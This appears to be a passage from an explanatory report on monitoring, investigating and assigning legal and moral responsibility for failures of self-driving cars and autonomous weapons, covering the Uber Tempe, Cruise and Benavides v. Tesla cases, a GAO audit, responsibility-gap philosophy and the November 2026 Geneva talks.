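Two incomplete lists of events can be used to estimate how many events both missed. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 40 cases of cars passing school buses, a school district records 20, and 10 cases are on both lists. The company found half of the district's cases, so it probably found about half of all cases, and the total is about 40 × 20 / 10 = 80. The two lists contain 50 different cases, so both missed about 30. The method assumes that the lists are independent. If both tend to include the most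 obvious cases, the true total is higher than the estimate.

Companies and regulators should watch a few indicators in addition to crashes:

| Indicator | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Failures per encounter with a bus, closure or police officer | Whether a repair worked, even if the fleet is growing |
| Repeats of a behaviour after a repair, whatever the cause | A second fault, or an incomplete repair |
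| Share of incidents that outsiders noticed first | How much the company's own monitoring misses |
| Time from the first event to a restriction | Whether the company acts before the next event |
| Results for each software version | A fault that arrived with an update |

### Weapons after fielding

Waymo owns its cars and can read the logs of every trip, but a loitering munition usually destroys its log when it hits something. It can transmit its last pictures before impact, but jamming may block them, so the army has the least data on how its weapons perform against strong defences.

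The records that do come back are also a biased sample. If the enemy hangs netting over five of ten tanks and the munition no longer recognises those five, its records will include pictures of the five tanks it attacked. They may contain none labelled as tanks under netting, in which case a network retrained on them will learn nothing about the tanks it missed. Wrong labels make this worse. If a unit labels everything the munition attacked as a tank, and 100 of 1,000 pictures show tractors, the new network will be trained on 100 tractors labelled as tanks.

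A unit that wants to retrain a weapon in the field therefore needs pictures from other sources, such as reconnaissance drones, and someone other than the weapon's crew to check the labels. Testers can then run the new network on their independent test set. If it passes, one unit could use it first in an area without civilians and keep the old version ready to reinstall. A substantial change may also require another senior review. This could take days rather than months if the test pictures and procedure already exist, but it is hard to improvise during a battle.

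The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 audit suggests that not every American program has planned for continuous monitoring. KJZZ reported that the auditors surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which include tools that identify targets. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which encourage such monitoring. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

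Some of these projects were at an early stage, so not knowing may only mean that nobody had decided yet. But monitoring is much easier to design in at the start, because engineers have to decide early what the weapon will record and transmit. The sample is also so small that, even if the auditors had picked the ten projects at random, the share of all projects with the same uncertainty could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. GAO's separate work on how federal agencies buy AI also lists early testing and continuous evaluation among the challenges officials named.

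In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten positions for the office that helps teach programs about the principles, but it had filled only three by February 2026. It agreed with the auditors' recommendations to address the understaffing and define the oversight office's duties more clearly, but had not acted on them by 22 October. Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than fielding imperfect systems. That may justify releasing a weapon sooner, but it isn't an argument against monitoring, which happens after release and would show whether the earlier release was worth the risk.

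## Investigating failures and deciding who answers for them

Even careful monitoring won't prevent every accident. When one happens, investigators try to learn why it happened and how to prevent another. Courts, prosecutors and commanders decide who should pay compensation or face punishment. Both groups need the same evidence, but people who fear punishment have a reason to withhold it.

### How an investigation works

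The first job is to preserve the data. Someone has to stop the vehicle from overwriting its memory, copy the logs to a place where nobody can edit them, and save the software version, map and settings that were in use when it crashed. If the fleet receives an update first, engineers may no longer be able to run that version.

Investigators then reconstruct the event moment by moment. They compare what was there with what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, where the software predicted it would go, and what command reached the brakes. A better sensor may be the remedy if the lidar never detected a pedestrian, but it won't help if the lidar detected her and the software predicted the wrong path. To test a suspected cause, engineers can rerun the event in simulation with that one fault corrected. If the car still hits her, they have to look for another cause.

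Investigating a failure should be separate from deciding who is to blame for it. Under international aviation rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent other accidents. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for road inspectors who have a similar role and do not establish blame or liability. In US lawsuits for damages, lawyers may use the facts that the National Transportation Safety Board gathers but not its conclusions about the cause.

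Investigators should publish the sequence of events and the design choices behind it, so that other companies can check their own vehicles for the same fault. Waymo's recall filings provide some of this information. A statement that a company has updated its software is of little use to other companies.

Engineers have to decide long before an accident what the system will record:

| What to record | What it can show |
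|---|---|
| Raw sensor data from before and after any contact, hard braking or takeover | Whether the person or object was detectable |
| Classifications, predicted paths and rejected plans | Why the system acted as it did |
| Modes, alerts, operator inputs and video of the operator | Who was in control, and what that person could have known |
| Versions of the software, map and settings | Which other vehicles have the same fault |
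| The state of radio links and outside data sources | Whether the information was current |
| Times from one shared clock | The order of events |

Investigators need a car's clocks to agree so that they can put events in the right order. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers six metres in 0.3 seconds. If the camera's clock and the brake computer's clock differ by 0.3 seconds, a car that braked before it reached a pedestrian could appear to have braked afterwards. The UN rules for automated lane keeping require a recorder that logs when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. This log can show whether the system or the person was driving, but to explain why the car crashed, investigators also need to know how the system classified the objects around it and what paths it predicted for them.

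### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with a human operator behind the wheel. Its sensors were working, and Uber gave investigators the full log. From it, the NTSB reconstructed how the software classified her:

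| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
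| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using its record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a new object each time and never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only after continuously classifying someone as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

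The car had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's own braking limits. It was about 22 metres away when the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second the software was meant to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert her.

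After the second had passed, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Police estimated the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, but immediate braking would at least have made the impact much slower. Volvo's own collision-avoidance system might also have helped, but it was designed to switch off while Uber's software was driving.

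The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely checked how its operators behaved. According to Streetsblog USA (2019), Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars five months before the crash, and its test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests.

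The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls this choice inexplicable because anyone who had supervised 72 routine trips around the same route would inevitably become less vigilant. His criticism is fair with respect to the order of causes, because Uber could have foreseen inattention and had several ways to guard against it, while the operator had no control over the braking design.

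In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The only person convicted was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. It also put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. These changes address causes that the conviction did not.

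### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom a human driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her at up to 7.7 mph while trying to pull over.

According to Cruise's recall filing, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to pull out of traffic after some kinds of crash instead of staying where it was. Engineers at Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise's lawyers hired, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not track her correctly after the impact. They concluded that an attentive human driver would have known about the collision and would not have driven on without checking.

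Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver, so even a perfect record over that distance would not have ruled out the fault. Engineers might have found it through a hazard analysis, by asking what would happen if the car pulled over with someone underneath. The company recalled 950 cars and changed the software so the cars would stay put after such a crash.

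Cruise's dealings with regulators harmed its business at least as much as the fault did. Cruise staff met officials the next day and played a video that included the dragging, but nobody mentioned it aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, found that connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing that part clearly. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had tried to deceive them.

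California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid the federal road regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. In a November 2024 agreement with prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, but the criminal case did not cover the driving itself. A month later, Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

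Quinn Emanuel's report and Exponent's technical appendix gave other companies a detailed account of the crash, although Cruise had chosen and paid both firms. An independent investigator could have asked the same questions without depending on Cruise for access.

### Benavides v. Tesla, 2025

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator, which prevented the system from braking. The car passed a stop sign at about 62 mph, ran off the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

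Their lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, monitored them too weakly, and encouraged them to trust it too much. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads. Tesla replied that McGee was speeding, overriding the system and looking away, and that no car at the time would have prevented the crash.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that the car had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn its users. It put two-thirds of the fault on the driver:

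| | Share of fault | Share of $129 million in compensation |
|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | About $86 million |
| Tesla | 33% | About $43 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, so a higher court could still change the result.

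The Washington Post reported that the car had sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes, but that the company told the victims' lawyers for years that it couldn't find it. A specialist working for them recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla described its conduct as a mistake, not deliberate concealment. Either way, the dispute matters for future investigations because the victims depended on the company they were suing for evidence of what its product had done.

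The jury's division is easier to defend than the result in Tempe because it accounts for both a driver's carelessness and a design that can make carelessness more dangerous. But the percentages are a judgement about fault, and another jury could reasonably choose 20 or 50 percent on the same evidence.

### Who pays after a civil crash

In Britain, a company that wants approval for a self-driving feature must become an "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. While the feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences, such as speeding. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding important safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover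 the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including updates, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. Victims still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right. The directive would have helped with the kind of missing data in the Benavides case. It deals only with compensation, so national law determines who faces prosecution.

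In the United States, most liability law comes from the states. A victim may claim that a company was negligent or that its product was defective. If the claim is that the design was defective, many courts expect the victim to show that a safer design was practical. When the product uses a neural network, the victim may need expert witnesses, access to the software and a simulation of the crash to show this. The cost can deter people with minor injuries from suing, but a jury can award punitive damages far larger than the victim's loss.

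Suppose a robotaxi update causes a crash that costs a cyclist 1 million, and the cyclist was 20 percent at fault for riding without lights.

| Place | Who pays | What the cyclist can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The car's insurer, which can then claim from the company | 800,000, without first proving a software defect |
| EU, in a product claim | The manufacturer | Up to 800,000, after proving a defect or benefiting from a presumption |
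| California | The company, if it was negligent or the product was defective | 800,000, after proving fault or a defect |
| Alabama | Possibly nobody | Possibly nothing, because a victim's own negligence can bar the claim |

The British scheme gets money to the victim fastest. But the insurer may settle the claim without anyone establishing why the car crashed, so the separate safety investigation still matters.

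### When a weapon hits the wrong people

Commanders are responsible for war crimes they order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a loitering munition can't commit a crime, and if no person committed one either, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish.

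Direct responsibility is also hard to establish. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. Suppose tests show a low error rate, a commander sends the munition after tanks in open desert, and it hits an ambulance. The commander did not mean to attack an ambulance and took reasonable care, so probably nobody has committed a war crime. That may change if the commander had test results showing that the munition flagged 40 percent of ambulances as targets, and sent it into a town anyway. Some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of deliberately attacking civilians. National military law can also punish negligence.

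In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. They had mistaken the hospital for a building that the Taliban had seized. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it found that nobody had meant to attack a hospital. Autonomy could make it more common for such attacks to end without charges, by spreading the mistake among developers, testers and commanders.

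States are responsible for violations of the law of war by their armed forces and may owe compensation, whether or not any individual is guilty. But an honest mistake may not violate the law if the attackers took all feasible precautions. Victims also depend on governments to pursue their claims. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Eight years later, the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

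Some of those families had sued the US government and the companies that built Aegis. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American law doesn't allow such suits over combat, and the court applied the same rule to the contractors. The Supreme Court set out another defence for contractors in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects a supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that hid the munition's results on ambulances would lose this defence, though a court might still dismiss the case because the deaths occurred in combat. A lawyer could also argue that nobody can precisely specify a network that learned its behaviour from pictures.

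American soldiers generally can't sue their government for injuries related to their service. Secrecy can end other lawsuits, because the government may withhold evidence that would reveal military secrets. An inspector with security clearance could examine such evidence without publishing it, but the public would have to trust that the inspector is independent.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

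Some philosophers argue that the problem is moral as well as legal. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the premise that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning may act on rules that neither its maker nor its operator chose or could have predicted. He concludes that it would then be unfair to blame either of them, and that there would be nobody else to blame.

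Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make such mistakes, the commander could not predict this one, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so it would be wrong to use the weapon at all. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) says that in practice, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

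One reply is that people can foresee a risk without foreseeing each event. If a weapon hits the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks, nobody can say which attack will go wrong, but an official who approves 5,000 should expect about five mistakes. The people who designed the weapon, judged the tests sufficient and chose where to use it can all explain and defend their decisions, and others can hold them to account for bad ones.

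Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before a mission, authorising particular actions in particular circumstances. The idea comes from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later can't decide. Commanders would prepare with simulations, slowed down for weapons that act too fast for people to follow and sped up for systems that do little for weeks. After an accident, investigators could compare what the weapon did with what the commander had authorised. Devitt accepts that it is an open question whether such systems are predictable enough.

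The reply works less well when hundreds of people each make a small contribution. An engineer may have mislabelled some pictures, a tester may have omitted ambulances at night, and an official may have accepted the report without noticing. Each failing might be too minor to justify serious punishment. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, warn of "organised irresponsibility" if nobody defines accountability in advance. An army can partly avoid this by naming one official who must answer for the whole approval. That official would sometimes take the blame for other people's mistakes, but senior officers and ministers already accept that as part of the job.

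The disagreement partly depends on what "responsible" means. If it means deserving criminal punishment for a particular death, there is probably a responsibility gap, although ordinary accidents leave the same gap. If it means having to explain a decision, correct the fault and compensate the victims, a government can assign that responsibility before anyone uses the weapon. Sparrow could still reply that when a machine kills someone who had surrendered, the family is owed more than an explanation and a payment.

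In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if that person had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Vasquez could probably have prevented it by watching the road, so she was not just a scapegoat. But she was the only person convicted, although Uber had designed the braking delay and removed her colleague from the car.

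### Measuring the operator's contribution

ResQu, Douer and Meyer's measure of the human share in an outcome, can help to expose a moral crumple zone before an accident. Suppose a weapon recommends attacking in half of all cases. The operator rejects one in five of those recommendations and always agrees when the weapon recommends holding fire, so an attack follows in 40 percent of cases. The operator's share is

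0.5 × *H*(0.2) / *H*(0.4) = 0.36 / 0.97 = 37 percent

where *H*(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability *p*. If the operator rejects only one in 50, the share falls to about 7 percent. An army that expected a share of 7 percent could hardly claim that the operator was the main safeguard.

Douer and Meyer also modelled an operator who makes the best use of all available information. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 percent. If the two are equally good, the operator's share is 40 to 60 percent when both are very capable and 60 to 80 percent when neither is. An operator who values outcomes very differently from the designers, for example one who worries far more about hitting civilians, will rely less on the machine and have a larger share.

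If the time available is ignored, the model gives the same share of responsibility whether the operator has to approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it. Governments often treat these as very different degrees of control. In practice the time available may matter a great deal, because an operator who is distracted for ten seconds prevents an attack that needs approval but allows one that goes ahead unless stopped.

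The measure is an average over many cases, so it can't determine who caused a particular accident. An operator with a 7 percent share may still have ignored an obvious ambulance. The measure also captures causal influence, not guilt. It is most useful in design, where a low share should prompt engineers either to give the operator independent information and more time, or to stop counting the operator as a safeguard.

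### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend its legal form, Anews reported.

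About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the final text uses "develop". The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia for the obstruction, according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

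The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called in June for the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC argues that existing law already limits these weapons but doesn't answer every question. In August, the ICRC and the UN jointly warned that responsibility for errors and violations would become harder to establish. After the conference, the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

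Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive about the result, calling it a "significant achievement" and saying that a binding agreement was still possible.

The existing law of war prohibits deliberate and indiscriminate attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons have long argued that this law is sufficient and that states should concentrate on applying it. But it doesn't specify how predictable an autonomous weapon must be, how long it may search for targets, or what records its users must keep. Without such rules, a commander can more easily claim that nobody could have foreseen a mistake.

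Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the consensus rule, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. A separate treaty could be stricter and might restrain even countries that refused to join, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined. A protocol that included those countries would cover more of the weapons, though they would probably accept only weaker rules.
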